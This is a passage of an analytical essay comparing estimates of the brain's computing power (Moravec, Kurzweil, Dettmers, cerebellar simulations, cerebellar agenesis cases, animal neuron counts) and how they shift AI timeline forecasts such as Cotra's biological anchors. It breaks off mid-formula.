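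Moravec checked his result against chess. Machines matched the world champion when they had about a thirtieth of human computing power on his scale, or roughly 3 × 10¹² instructions per second. He thought Garry Kasparov could plausibly apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth, so the figures seemed to agree.

The check is weak because nobody has measured Kasparov's efficiency, and a different guess would support a different total. Later chess programs also suggest a much lower efficiency. In a 2018 remark quoted in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Paul Christiano said that a brain much smaller than an insect's could play chess much better than a human.

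### Kurzweil's piece of cerebellum

Ray Kurzweil applied the method to the cerebellum in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). A University of Texas simulation of a region with 10⁴ neurons took about 10⁸ calculations per second, or about 10⁴ per neuron. Kurzweil multiplied this by 10¹¹ neurons to get 10¹⁵ calculations per second for the whole brain.

The arithmetic is correct, and using 86 billion neurons instead of 100 billion barely changes the result. But Kurzweil could also have scaled up by mass or by synapses. At the cerebellum's normal density, tissue with 10⁴ neurons weighs about 22 micrograms and contains about a million synapses. The table compares the results, using 1.8 × 10¹⁴ synapses for the whole brain.

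| Sample | What the estimate holds constant | Brain's size relative to the sample | Total for the brain (per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retina (10⁹ per second) | Cost per neuron | 860 times | 8.6 × 10¹¹ |
| Retina | Cost per gram | 75,000 times | 7.5 × 10¹³ |
| Piece of cerebellum (10⁸ per second) | Cost per neuron | 8.6 million times | 8.6 × 10¹⁴ |
| Piece of cerebellum | Cost per gram | 68 million times | 6.8 × 10¹⁵ |
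| Piece of cerebellum | Cost per synapse | 180 million times | 1.8 × 10¹⁶ |

An estimate scaled up from the cerebellum can vary by a factor of about 20, depending on what it is scaled by. A sample of ten thousand cerebellar neurons in their natural proportions would include only about four Purkinje cells, and nearly all the rest would be granule cells. The cortex has about 86 times as many synapses per neuron as the cerebellum, so if the program has to process each synapse, the computing power per neuron measured on this sample is probably too low for the cortex. The scaled-up total would be about right for the cerebellum, because its neurons are similar to those in the sample.

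Kurzweil's figure also may not be independent of estimates based on cells. His 10⁴ calculations per second per neuron is the same as Carlsmith's middle figure for updating a simple neuron model every millisecond. If the Texas simulation updated each neuron separately, Kurzweil measured the computation needed to copy the circuit, which could be far more than the computation needed to perform its function.

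### Dettmers's 10²¹

Tim Dettmers, who writes about deep learning, also started from the cerebellum in a 2015 blog post, but he estimated 1.075 × 10²¹ FLOP/s for the whole brain, about a million times Kurzweil's figure. He argued that Kurzweil relied on outdated neuroscience and that a single neuron does as much as a convolutional network, a kind of artificial network used to recognise images. He concluded from this estimate that a technological singularity, or runaway growth in machine intelligence, was unlikely this century.

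A convolutional network slides a filter, a small grid of weights, across its input. At each position it multiplies the weights by the values beneath them and adds the results. The number of multiplications is roughly the number of input values times the number of weights. Dettmers modelled a neuron's dendrites as a filter of this kind, with one dimension for the dendrites, one for their branches and one for time. He used five time-steps because people take up to about 200 milliseconds, or six frames of ordinary video, to recognise an object.

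| | Granule cell | Purkinje cell |
|---|---|---|
| Input values (synapses × time-steps) | 15 × 5 = 75 | 100,000 × 5 = 500,000 |
| Weights in the filter | 3 × 4 × 5 = 60 | 10 × 1,000 × 5 = 50,000 |
| Multiplications per cell | 4,500 | 2.5 × 10¹⁰ |
| Number of cells | 50 billion | 100 million |
| Multiplications for all cells | 2.3 × 10¹⁴ | 2.5 × 10¹⁸ |

These figures reproduce nearly all of Dettmers's total. If there is one addition for each multiplication and the calculation repeats 200 times per second (the firing rate he attributes to Kurzweil's method), the Purkinje cells need 10²¹ FLOP/s. Dettmers may have combined the numbers differently, but in this reconstruction the granule cells contribute less than one ten-thousandth of the total, and the result depends almost entirely on how he modelled a Purkinje cell.

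The sliding filter makes the largest difference. It multiplies each input by every weight in the filter, as though each synapse moved along the whole dendritic tree instead of staying in one place. If a Purkinje cell multiplies each input by the strength of its synapse and adds up the results, 100,000 synapses need 100,000 multiplications per update, 250,000 times fewer than in the table. Dettmers himself reports that Purkinje cells add up their inputs linearly.

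Brain simulations usually calculate the flow of charge with Euler's method, which advances an equation in small steps. He accepted that this takes little computation and is accurate enough to reproduce the activity of real neurons, but he used convolution instead because he thought such a simulation couldn't learn useful weights. However, the standard theory of the cerebellum already includes a learning rule that changes one weight per synapse and needs few extra operations.

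His count of Purkinje cells is also about three times too high. The total for all Purkinje cells falls from 10²¹ to 1.2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s if we use 30.5 million cells and a simple weighted sum, but keep 100,000 inputs per cell and 200 updates per second. His other basic counts are reasonable. *Towards a Bio-Inspired Real-Time Neuromorphic Cerebellum* also gives 50 billion granule cells and about 100,000 parallel fibre inputs per Purkinje cell.

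However, his average of 25,000 synapses per cerebellar neuron contradicts his total of 10 trillion synapses for the whole brain. It would give the cerebellum alone about 1.6 × 10¹⁵ synapses, 160 times that total. The true average is about 100 synapses per cerebellar neuron.

Dettmers regarded his estimate as a lower bound because it left out glia, gene regulation and most of the chemistry inside cells. Those omissions could raise the requirement, but they don't justify the sliding filter. He also concluded that the cerebellum does almost all of the brain's computation, while the cerebral cortex performs almost all of its important functions. The first claim is unlikely because the cerebellum uses only a small share of the brain's energy.

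### What simulations have needed

A simulation of a network with as many neurons as the human cerebellum provides a check on both estimates. *Simulation of a Human-Scale Cerebellar Network Model on the K Computer* (Yamaura, Igarashi and Yamazaki, 2020) describes a model with 68.6 billion neurons and 5.4 trillion synapses. It ran on the K computer, a Japanese supercomputer with 82,944 processors and a peak speed of 1.13 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s.

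The program divided the cerebellum into one-square-millimetre tiles and assigned one to each processor. This works well because most connections in the cerebellum are short, so a tile exchanges spikes mainly with its neighbours. The team tested the network on the optokinetic response, a reflex in which the eyes follow a moving scene. The simulated Purkinje cells changed their firing by amounts similar to those recorded in animals. The model couldn't learn, because its synapses were fixed.

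Simulating one second of activity took 578 seconds. A computer that ran the same program in real time would therefore need a peak speed of

578 × 1.13 × 10¹⁶ = 6.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s.

This is 6,500 times Kurzweil's total for the whole brain, but only about 1/165 of Dettmers's.

The calculation greatly overstates the arithmetic that the model needs, because it assumes that every processor worked at peak speed all the time. Communication between processors took 202 of the 578 seconds. The program also updated each neuron every tenth of a millisecond. If each update takes 20 FLOP, the neurons need 1.4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, less than 1/400 of the figure above. Updating them once a millisecond would reduce this to 1.4 × 10¹⁵. Spikes through synapses would add only about 10¹³ per second at the model's granule cell rate of 1.9 spikes per second.

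A test on 1,024 processors also suggests that spikes accounted for little of the running time. Simulating one second took 403 seconds when the input cells fired 8 times a second, and 416 seconds when they fired 50 times a second. The program apparently spent nearly all its time on work it had to do at every time-step, whatever the cells were doing.

The model has the right number of neurons for a human cerebellum but isn't a close copy of one. It has 1,024 Purkinje cells per tile, or about 85 million in total, nearly three times the real number. Even if every synapse in the model were on a Purkinje cell, each of these cells would have only about 63,000, compared with the usual estimate of 200,000 for a real one. A more accurate model might need more computing power, especially if it included learning.

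The cerebellum has 80% of the brain's neurons, so Yamaura and colleagues suggest that simulating it completes 80% of a human-scale brain simulation. But the simulated neurons have 5.4 trillion synapses, only 3% of the brain's total. Two models of the cerebral cortex that they cite, both run on the same supercomputer, show how much this difference matters. The table converts each model's slowdown into FLOP/s in the same way, using a lower peak speed for the third model because it ran on fewer processors.

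| Model | Neurons | Synapses | Seconds per simulated second | Implied FLOP/s | FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP/s per synapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cerebellum, MONET program | 68.6 billion | 5.4 trillion | 578 | 6.5 × 10¹⁸ | 9.5 × 10⁷ | 1.2 × 10⁶ |
| Cortex, NEST program | 1.51 billion | 16.8 trillion | about 800 | 9.0 × 10¹⁸ | 6.0 × 10⁹ | 5.4 × 10⁵ |
| Cortex, MONET program | 6.04 billion | 24.5 trillion | 322 | 2.8 × 10¹⁸ | 4.6 × 10⁸ | 1.1 × 10⁵ |

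The two cortical models differ by a factor of 13 in computing per neuron, so these figures depend in large part on the program rather than the brain. Comparing the two MONET models removes some of this difference between programs. The cortex model took about five times as much computing per neuron as the cerebellum model, but only about a tenth as much per synapse.

Scaling the MONET cortex up to 16.3 billion neurons gives 7.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, and scaling it up to 1.4 × 10¹⁴ synapses gives 1.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. The cerebellum would then account for 29% to 47% of the combined total. That is well below its share of neurons but well above its share of synapses.

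Yamaura and colleagues expected their model to run in real time on the K computer's successor, Fugaku, because Fugaku would have about 100 times the computing capability. But a hundredfold speedup would still leave the model about six times too slow. Fugaku's peak speed is about 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, or 35 times the K computer's, and a speedup of that size would leave the model about 16 times too slow. Running it in real time would also require a more efficient program.

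Smaller models of the cerebellum already run in real time. *Real-World-Time Simulation of Memory Consolidation in a Large-Scale Cerebellar Model* (Gosui and Yamazaki, 2016) describes one with more than a million neurons that ran on four GPUs with time-steps of one millisecond. This was fast enough to study five days of learning in the optokinetic response, which would take almost eight years at the K computer's slowdown. The Shoubu supercomputer ran a billion neurons in real time on 1,024 chips. With the same number of neurons per chip, a human-scale model would need about 70,000 chips.

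*Real-Time Simulation of a Cerebellar Scaffold Model on Graphics Processing Units* proposes adding GPUs to simulate many modules of the cerebellum together. It also cites recordings in which all the small zones of the cerebellar cortex were active simultaneously, so running only the modules that a task needs may not save much computing.

### Doing the job without copying the cells

All these simulations update individual neurons, but a program that only has to produce the same behaviour might not need to. Carlsmith describes a circuit of about 30 neurons that produces rhythms to control the stomach muscles of crabs and their relatives. A programmer could probably generate such a rhythm without modelling any neurons. A neuron that helps locusts avoid collisions seems to use its dendrites and cell body to calculate logarithms, multiply and add, which a computer can do in a few steps.

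The brain may also use many neurons where a program would need only one number. Markus Meister, a neuroscientist whom Carlsmith consulted, suggested that the brain uses large groups of neurons to represent a single quantity because individual neurons are too unreliable. Digital hardware doesn't have this problem. Recordings from local networks suggest that a thousand neurons carry only about ten independent quantities. If so, and if updating each quantity takes as much computation as updating one neuron, a program could use a hundredth of the computing power needed to model every neuron. Carlsmith says this possibility would be first on his list for further research.

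This saving may not apply to granule cells, because according to the Marr–Albus theory they increase the variety of patterns. A program might still produce that variety with less computation, as Albus's robot controller CMAC does.

Examples from engineered machines show that copying a system at the wrong level can waste a lot of computing. Carlsmith's transistor-based estimate for the V100 chip was about 200,000 times too high. When programmers simulated every transistor of the MOS 6502, a processor that normally ran at about 1 million cycles per second, the simulation ran at only about 1,000 cycles per second on a computer running at about 1 billion.

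In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Steven Byrnes uses the Super Nintendo, a games console from 1990, to show that imitating a machine more exactly takes more computing power. The console generally ran at 3 million cycles per second. PCs running at 25 million cycles per second could imitate it well enough to play its games, sometimes with corrections for particular games, but a program that reproduced its behaviour almost perfectly needed a PC running at 3 billion. Simulating a machine's transistors takes still more computing power, and in 2011 the fastest PCs could not do this in real time even for the 1972 game *Pong*.

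It's unclear how large a discount this justifies for the brain. Neurons aren't transistors, and the same reasoning could show that an estimate is too low if neuron models leave out something the brain needs. Dividing Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s by the full 200,000 would give 5 × 10⁹ FLOP/s, only five times what Moravec thought one retina needs. That seems too little for a whole human brain, even if Moravec's estimate is crude.

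Byrnes suggests a smaller reduction. He starts with 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ spikes through synapses per second and counts 1 FLOP for each, partly because one proposed model of what dendrites do is little more than a few ANDs and ORs. He then argues that a programmer who understood the brain's learning algorithms could write them directly for a computer chip instead of simulating the neurons that run them. He guesses that this would reduce the computation needed by a factor of perhaps 100, but says he has no justification for the number.

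Applying that factor would give 10¹¹ to 10¹² FLOP/s. Byrnes leaves his upper bound at 10¹⁴, which he considers very conservative. In January 2023 he gave a 75% probability that one high-end gaming PC could run a human-level AI at human speed, given a few years to improve the algorithm. In June 2024 he wrote that he still stood by this, though he had become less sure of his estimate of how much information a brain stores.

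Evolution may have left room for such savings. Carlsmith notes that a brain has to fit inside a skull, run on little energy, grow from a limited genome, and work with slow and unreliable parts. Evolution also couldn't redesign it from scratch. Byrnes argues that the whole cerebellum is a way of coping with slow signals between neurons. Chips send signals much faster, so a program might need less of what the cerebellum does, although a robot with slow sensors and motors would still have delays to predict.

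Dettmers thinks it is arrogant to expect to do better than the brain. Large brains need a lot of energy, so he expects evolution to have optimised them thoroughly, and he points to hundreds of types of neuron with specialised roles. He accepts that engineers need not copy everything, since aeroplanes fly well without copying the complicated details of a bird's flight, but he asks how engineers can know which details to leave out. He also objects that nobody can disprove the claim that better algorithms exist, and that the only way to prove it is to produce one.

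That last objection also applies to his own side, since nobody can prove that no better algorithm exists. But someone who relies on the lower figures needs evidence that a program that uses less computing power can do the same job, and no such evidence exists for most brain circuits. The examples that work may be unusually easy. Eve Marder, an expert on the crab circuit, told Carlsmith that most models of it can't reproduce its smooth transitions from one rhythm to another. Even for the retina, one of the best-understood circuits, no artificial version came close to restoring normal sight when Carlsmith wrote, though the main obstacle was connecting a device to the optic nerve, and Meister thought the computation itself was fairly well understood.

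The roundworm *C. elegans* is harder for the optimists to explain. It has only about 300 neurons, and computing power doesn't seem to be the main barrier to simulating them. Yet Stephen Larson, who works on a project to build a digital copy of the worm, told Carlsmith that no model captured even half of the behaviour the worm's nervous system produces.

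## Whether the cerebellum can be left out

An estimate for a machine that thinks but doesn't move might leave out the cerebellum altogether. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The cerebellum has about 80% of the brain's neurons.
2. Some people born without a cerebellum think nearly normally.
3. Therefore, a machine that only has to think needs about 80% less computing power than an estimate for the whole brain suggests.

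Dario Amodei suggested to Carlsmith that the cerebellum might be unnecessary for some tasks. The cerebellum holds roughly 80% of the brain's neurons on any published count, and an 80% reduction would lower Carlsmith's estimate from 10¹⁵ FLOP/s to 2 × 10¹⁴. Carlsmith discusses the idea under the heading "Do we need the whole brain?" but doubts that the reduction would be that large. The claim that some tasks don't need the cerebellum depends on a small number of medical cases.

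### People born without a cerebellum

Cerebellar agenesis is the absence of a cerebellum from birth. The first known report dates from 1831. *Cerebellar Agenesis* (1992, updated 2023), a guide from the US National Organization for Rare Disorders, explains that in some cases the cerebellum never formed and in others it was destroyed after forming. Small remnants usually survive.

The belief that people without a cerebellum can be entirely normal comes largely from the case of a man known as H.C., who died in London in 1939, aged 76. His unclaimed body went to a medical school for dissection, where the missing cerebellum was discovered. Anatomists in Cambridge later used the brain for teaching, and many of them believed he had moved normally. In 1994 Mitchell Glickstein called this a myth. He had found no evidence of how H.C. moved, and every case with a full clinical description showed clear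 movement problems.

*Cerebellar agenesis revisited* (Boyd, 2010) describes H.C.'s records, which were later found in a garage. The death certificate lists his occupation as manual labourer. The hospital notes begin when he was 67 and already had dementia. A neurologist found that he had slow, slurred speech, a fair memory for events in his own life and limited general knowledge. The records support Boyd's conclusion that a person can live independently and do manual work with only a small nodule of cerebellar tissue. They include no tests from before his dementia, so they provide little evidence of how well he could think.

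Lemon and Edgley (2010), in *Life without a cerebellum*, compare H.C. with H.K., a 59-year-old woman whose case Dagmar Timmann and colleagues reported in 2003. A scan after a sudden loss of hearing showed only traces of a cerebellum. She worked in an electronics workshop, but had started to speak late and had never learned to read or write. She was clumsy with her hands and had trouble adjusting her grip in advance when she handled objects. Tests found mild to moderate impairments in IQ, planning, attention, spatial perception and several kinds of memory.

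Timmann's team couldn't tell how much of this came from H.K.'s movement problems. A person who has to control their posture consciously has less attention left for a test. A child who speaks unclearly and handles objects badly may also learn less.

In *A new case of complete primary cerebellar agenesis*, Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2014) describe a young woman in China with no cerebellum. She didn't walk unaided until she was seven, and people couldn't understand her speech until she was six. In *Absence of associative motor learning and impaired time perception*, Wu, Yao and colleagues (2018) tested a 26-year-old woman who appears to be the same patient. Her movement problems were only mild to moderate. But after a week of training she still hadn't learned to blink in time for an expected stimulus, a standard test of cerebellar learning that H.K. also failed. When she tried to reproduce time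 intervals, she made those under a second too long and longer ones too short. The rest of the brain seems to compensate for some of what the cerebellum does, but not for this kind of learning and timing.

The best evidence for nearly normal thinking without a cerebellum is a 55-year-old accountant described in *Two Curious Cases of Complete Cerebellar Agenesis* (Leck and Pickett, 2021). She was slow to develop, and doctors diagnosed cerebral palsy when she was two. Nobody scanned her brain until she sought help for back pain. She had slurred speech and poor balance, and had broken bones in falls. The paper reports a neurological examination but no tests of memory or reasoning, so her job is the main evidence of how well she thinks. The other patient, a retired mechanic of 70, had severely slurred speech, and his mother had taken him out of school after the fifth grade.

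Brief summaries can make people without a cerebellum sound less impaired than they were. *Looking at Cerebellar Malformations through Text-Mined Interactomes of Mice and Humans* (2009) describes a 38-year-old with virtually no cerebellum who had apparently been capable of all common human activities. Leck and Pickett list a 38-year-old, probably the same person, whose missing cerebellum was found at autopsy, but they mention a cognitive delay. Fiez and Stoodley (2024), in *Small but Mighty*, call normal life without a cerebellum a "neuromyth" and say that every well-studied case included problems with both movement and thinking.

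The published cases may not be typical. *Cerebellar Agenesis and Bilateral Polimicrogyria* (2022) notes that many people with the condition die early, so the adults doctors examine may be the less severely affected ones. On the other hand, people with few symptoms have little reason to get a brain scan, and both H.K. and the accountant had gone to a doctor about something else. Wu and colleagues knew of only eleven living cases.

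The evidence supports a weaker version of the second premise. People without a cerebellum can talk, reason and hold jobs, including at least one skilled office job. But H.K., the patient tested on the widest range of abilities, was impaired in most of them.

### Losing a cerebellum and never having one

Lemon and Edgley point out that people born without a cerebellum move much better than adults who suddenly lose the use of theirs. They attribute this to the developing brain's ability to reorganise. The other parts of the brain that control movement showed no obvious abnormality in H.C. or H.K., but may work quite differently from those in other people.

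For thinking, by contrast, early damage generally seems to be worse than late damage. Fiez and Stoodley report that lasting cognitive problems are common in children who were born prematurely or were treated for a tumour in the cerebellum, but prematurity and cancer treatment can also harm the rest of the brain. Better evidence comes from children with a malformed cerebellum, whose development is generally worse when the malformation is more severe.

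Compensation may also weaken with age. *The neural underpinnings of cognitive and postural profile of a young adult* (2026) describes a 41-year-old man whose cerebellum may have been abnormally small from birth. He had problems with movement first, and his attention and planning declined later. This is a single case, and continuing tissue loss could explain it equally well.

Damage to the cerebellum harms thinking more when it happens early in life, so leaving the cerebellum out is riskier for a program that still has to learn than for one that runs a mind that has already learned. The childhood cases suggest that learning without a cerebellum takes longer and may never reach the same level.

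Leaving out the cerebellum could increase the total computation needed if learning then takes much longer. Most children walk at about one, but Yu and colleagues' patient did so at seven. Suppose she did the same learning as other children, only more slowly. If the cerebellum accounts for 80% of the brain's computation, her brain used 7 × 0.2 = 1.4 times as much computation before she walked as other children's brains do before they walk. If it accounts for 10%, her brain used 7 × 0.9 = 6.3 times as much. These figures are only an illustration, since the age at which a child walks depends on growth as well as learning. A machine that only thinks doesn't need to walk, but the patient's speech was also years late.

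### What an estimate could save

Compensation means that the accountant's brain doesn't work like an ordinary brain with the cerebellum removed. This doesn't undermine the argument, because Carlsmith's method estimates only how much computing power is enough. If her brain can do accounting, then enough computing power to match it is enough for accounting, however her brain is organised. The scans show no sign that the rest of her brain is unusually large, and her brainstem is thinner than normal. It is therefore reasonable to infer that a machine could do her job with the computing power of a brain that has no cerebellum.

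Carlsmith's first objection is that leaving out the cerebellum would reduce the computing power needed by 80% only if it were proportional to the number of neurons, rather than to mass, energy use or synapses.

He also mentions hemispherectomy, an operation in which surgeons remove or disconnect one half of the cerebrum, usually to stop severe epilepsy. In 2004 Pulsifer and colleagues reported on 71 people who had had it. Of the 53 with comparable IQ scores, 34 had scores that changed by less than 15 points between the operation and a later test. If survival without a cerebellum justified leaving it out of an estimate, survival without half of the cerebral cortex would seem to justify leaving that out too. The table shows how each omission would change an estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, using the earlier counts and treating a hemispherectomy as the loss of half the cortex.

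| Computing power proportional to | FLOP/s without the cerebellum | FLOP/s without half of the cortex |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 2.0 × 10¹⁴ | 9.1 × 10¹⁴ |
| Mass | 9.0 × 10¹⁴ | 5.9 × 10¹⁴ |
| Synapses | 9.6 × 10¹⁴ | 6.1 × 10¹⁴ |

Leaving out half of the cortex would lower an estimate based on mass or synapse count by four to ten times as much as leaving out the cerebellum would, but few people would conclude that half of the cortex does nothing important.

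The operation is weak evidence that a healthy half is unnecessary. The diseased half may already have been doing little, and the scores compare patients with themselves before the operation, not with healthy people. The age at which the half is lost also matters. Fiez and Stoodley note that children can keep remarkably good language after losing the left half early in life, although it normally handles most language. *The cerebellum specializes for language* reports on a person, C1, who has lacked the entire left half of the cerebrum since birth. The right side of C1's cerebellum, which normally works with the missing half, still responds to language.

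The reductions in estimated computing power from leaving out the cerebellum and from leaving out half of the cortex can't simply be added together. A brain can lose one part because other parts take over some of its work, and nobody in these studies lacked both.

Carlsmith's more important objection is that his estimate has to cover every task the brain can do. He suggests that neurosurgery and calligraphy probably depend on the cerebellum. The patients' clumsiness supports him, since none of them is known to have mastered a skill that requires such fine control. Lemon and Edgley wonder whether people seem to manage without a cerebellum partly because most of us make little use of ours. They suggest comparing the patients with brilliant musicians and athletes instead.

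A forecaster can choose a narrower set of tasks. Carlsmith accepts that language, scientific reasoning and understanding other people may not need the whole brain, and these matter more to many AI developers than calligraphy does. But the forecaster also has to choose a standard of performance. The case reports show that people without a cerebellum can do ordinary work, while forecasts of human-level AI are usually about systems that match or exceed skilled professionals. Fiez and Stoodley argue that a patient can score within the normal range on a test and still be slower, less flexible or worse at learning than they would have been with a healthy cerebellum.

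Carlsmith adds that it would be surprising if evolution had kept large parts of the brain that use a lot of energy but are strictly unnecessary. This is a good reason to think that the cerebellum helps animals survive, but helping them move well is enough to explain why evolution kept it. The argument doesn't show that a machine without a body would need a cerebellum.

Leaving out the cerebellum, which has about 80% of the brain's neurons, reduces an estimate based on neuron count by a factor of five. That is the largest possible reduction, and it is modest compared with Carlsmith's plausible range, which covers a factor of 10,000. If the estimate is based on mass or synapses instead, the reduction is 10% or less, far too small to matter given the uncertainty.

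### Slow nerves

Byrnes's view of the cerebellum gives a different reason for leaving it out. He thinks it exists to cope with slow signals in the brain, by learning which signal the cortex is about to send in a given situation and sending the same signal early. This would explain why the cerebellum has so many cells, since the cortex has a great many outputs, to other parts of the cortex as well as to the muscles, and more information about the situation improves the predictions.

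Signals are delayed much less in a computer than in the brain. A nerve signal that travels at 10 metres per second takes 10 milliseconds to cross 10 centimetres of brain, while an electrical signal in a wire covers the same distance in about half a nanosecond, 20 million times faster. If the cerebellum only made up for slow nerves, a program running on a chip would have little use for it, and the computing power saved by leaving it out wouldn't depend on what people without a cerebellum can do.

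Robots still face delays outside the chip. A camera that takes 30 images per second supplies information up to 33 milliseconds old, and motors take time to respond. If the total delay is 80 milliseconds, a robot hand moving at one metre per second is 8 centimetres from its last recorded position. The program has to predict the hand's position, as a person's brain does.

That prediction can take very little computation. Since the 1950s, engineers have used programs that compensate for delays. A standard method for an arm with six joints tracks 12 numbers, the position and speed of each joint, and needs perhaps five multiplications of 12 × 12 matrices per update. Each multiplication takes about 3,500 FLOP, so a thousand updates per second take less than 2 × 10⁷ FLOP/s. If the brain needs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the cerebellum's share is at least 4 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, or two million times as much.

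The robot in this comparison has an easier task, because an engineer has already described its arm in equations. A person has to learn how their body moves, and how that changes when they carry a heavy bag, hold a wet glass or have a tired arm. The calculation shows only that handling the delay doesn't by itself require billions of cells.

Fast computers sometimes benefit from early guesses too. In 2022 Yaniv Leviathan and colleagues at Google described a method that made a large language model write two to three times faster in their tests. A much smaller model predicts the next few words, and the large model checks them all at once instead of producing them one at a time. The small model could have less than a hundredth as many weights as the large one, so if a program needs something like Byrnes's cerebellum, that part may be small.

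Byrnes's theory also leaves out some of what the cerebellum seems to do. An animal that learns to blink just before a puff of air has to predict when the puff will come, however fast its nerves are. The same is true of a mouse that waits a second or two for a reward while its granule cells stay active. A machine may also need to make such predictions about the world. And if the cerebellum helps to train the developing cortex, as the childhood cases suggest, faster nerves wouldn't remove the need for that training either. The argument from slow nerves therefore supports replacing the cerebellum with something smaller better than it supports leaving out all of its functions.

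### Elephants, parrots and crows

An animal's total number of neurons does not measure its ability. Herculano-Houzel and colleagues counted about 257 billion neurons in the brain of an African elephant, three times the human total, but all but about 6 billion of them were in the cerebellum. By contrast, in 2016 Seweryn Olkowicz and colleagues found that the small brains of parrots and songbirds, including ravens and other members of the crow family, have tightly packed neurons, many of them in the pallium, the part of a bird's forebrain that does much of what the cerebral cortex does in mammals.

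| Animal | Brain mass (g) | Neurons (billions) | In the cortex or pallium (billions) | Elsewhere (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 1,509 | 86 | 16.3 | 70 |
| African elephant | about 4,600 | 257 | 5.6 | 251 |
| Rhesus macaque | 87 | 6.4 | 1.7 | 4.7 |
| Blue-and-yellow macaw | 21 | 3.1 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| Raven | 14 | 2.2 | 1.2 | 1.0 |

A macaw's brain has a quarter the mass of a macaque's but slightly more neurons in the forebrain region the table compares. Parrots and crows can solve problems, use tools and plan about as well as monkeys, and sometimes as well as apes. Neither brain mass nor the total number of neurons would predict this. If each neuron needed the same computing power, an elephant's brain would need about 80 times as much as a macaw's, and the cerebellum would account for nearly all of the difference.

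The number of neurons in the cortex or pallium matches common impressions of intelligence better. It puts humans well above elephants, and macaws level with macaques. But this measure also has exceptions. In 2014 Heidi Mortensen and colleagues estimated from tissue slices that the long-finned pilot whale has about 37 billion neurons in its neocortex, more than twice the human figure. If that count is right, either pilot whales are much more intelligent than people suppose or cortical neuron counts aren't a reliable measure of intelligence across species.

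The elephant's cerebellum may help to control its trunk, which can pick up a single leaf or move a heavy log. A ranking of animals by problem solving wouldn't measure that skill, so the elephant example doesn't show that cerebellar neurons do nothing useful. An estimate of the computation needed for every task an elephant can do would have to include whatever the trunk requires.

Comparisons with other mammals also give a reason not to dismiss the cerebellum. In most species studied, it has roughly four neurons for every neuron in the cortex. The human ratio, 4.2, fits this pattern, while the elephant's is about 45. Fiez and Stoodley point out that the outer parts of the cerebellum expanded along with the areas of the cortex that handle complex thought, which suggests that the two evolved together. A larger cortex may be more useful with a larger cerebellum to support it, but both could also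 have grown because the same pattern of development produces them.

Comparisons between species are therefore evidence against using total neuron count as a measure of general ability, but they can't provide a better conversion into FLOP/s. An animal's neurons may differ from a person's in size, connections and firing rate, and the elephant figures come from a single animal. The comparisons also can't exclude the cerebellum's effects, because every animal in the table has one.

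## What the choice of count does to AI forecasts

A forecaster who dates human-level AI by computing power compares a fixed requirement with a supply that grows by some multiple every year. If the requirement is wrong by some factor, the date moves by

years = log(factor) ÷ log(yearly growth)

If available computing power grows tenfold a year, a requirement set ten times too high makes the forecast one year late, and one set a thousand times too high makes it three years late. The choice of which brain cells to count can therefore change the FLOP/s estimate by a large factor but move the forecast date only slightly. How far the date moves depends on the growth rate and on how many times the brain figure enters the calculation.

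### Dates from running compute

Early forecasters asked only when a computer could run as fast as a brain. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recounts how his own answer changed. In the early 1970s he compared switching operations in the brain with those in computer circuits and estimated that matching the brain would take about 10¹² operations per second, a million times the speed of AI researchers' computers. He thought an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could reach that speed in ten years by linking a million of Intel's new single-chip computers.

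In the mid-1980s Hans Moravec estimated the retina's computing power, scaled it up by the number of neurons in the brain, and got 10¹³ operations per second. He expected a $10,000 computer to reach this by 2020 or 2030. In the 1990s he scaled up by volume instead, because the retina's neurons are small, and got 10¹⁴. He expected a $1,000 computer to reach that by about 2030.

Changing the count from neurons to volume raised the requirement tenfold, and the lower price made the target another ten times harder to reach. The forecast date hardly changed because new data showed the cost of computing falling faster than before. *When will computer hardware match the human brain* (Moravec, 1998) says computer capacity doubled every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s and every 12 months in the late 1990s. A hundredfold increase takes 13 years if capacity doubles every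 two years, and less than seven if it doubles every 12 months.

Moravec's hardware forecast has held up fairly well. The RTX 4090 gaming card, which went on sale in 2022 for about $1,600, reaches 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, although one FLOP is not quite equivalent to one of his instructions. Human-level AI did not arrive with this hardware, and Moravec had not expected it to. In *Rise of the Robots*, he predicted that robots with computers of this speed would start to rival human intelligence by 2050.

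Kurzweil settled on 10¹⁶ calculations per second for the brain. His appendix *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005) fits a curve with an increasing growth rate to a century of computers, and predicts that $1,000 would buy that much computing power around 2023. The appendix also gives a figure of 10¹⁹ calculations per second for simulating the nonlinear behaviour of every neuron and connection. On his curve, $1,000 buys that much in 2031 or 2032, so a requirement a thousand times higher delays the date by less than nine years. Leaving out the cerebellum would make the date about two years earlier, if every neuron needs the same amount of computing.

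According to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, Kurzweil expected that by 2029 a machine would pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person through conversation. He put the Singularity in 2045. That date also depends on his estimate of 10¹⁶ calculations per second for one brain. He multiplied this by ten billion people to get 10²⁶ calculations per second for all of humanity, and expected $1,000 to buy that much computing power by the mid-2040s.

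As Carlsmith notes, both men knew that hardware was not enough and gave further reasons to expect that the software would be developed. Machine learning makes part of the software problem measurable, because training uses computation and data to produce programs that nobody knows how to write by hand. Forecasters can therefore try to estimate how much training compute a human-level system would take.

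### Cotra's steps

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, tried to answer that question for Open Philanthropy. TAI stands for transformative AI, which would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. For most of her estimates, she used the brain to set the size of a model, then worked out how much computation training it would take.

1. **Running compute.** Her central estimate for the brain was 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. She allowed the model ten times as much, based on how sophisticated the network designs of 2020 seemed, which gives 10¹⁶ FLOP per "subjective second". This is the time in which the model processes as much data as a person does in one second.
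2. **Parameters.** Typical networks did 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter each time they processed an input, and she thought 0.1 to 10 inputs per second would be enough. Together these imply 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ parameters. She used a central value of 3 × 10¹⁴.
3. **Training.** She multiplied the running compute by the amount of experience that a model of this size would need:

Training FLOP = F × H × (K × Pᵅ)

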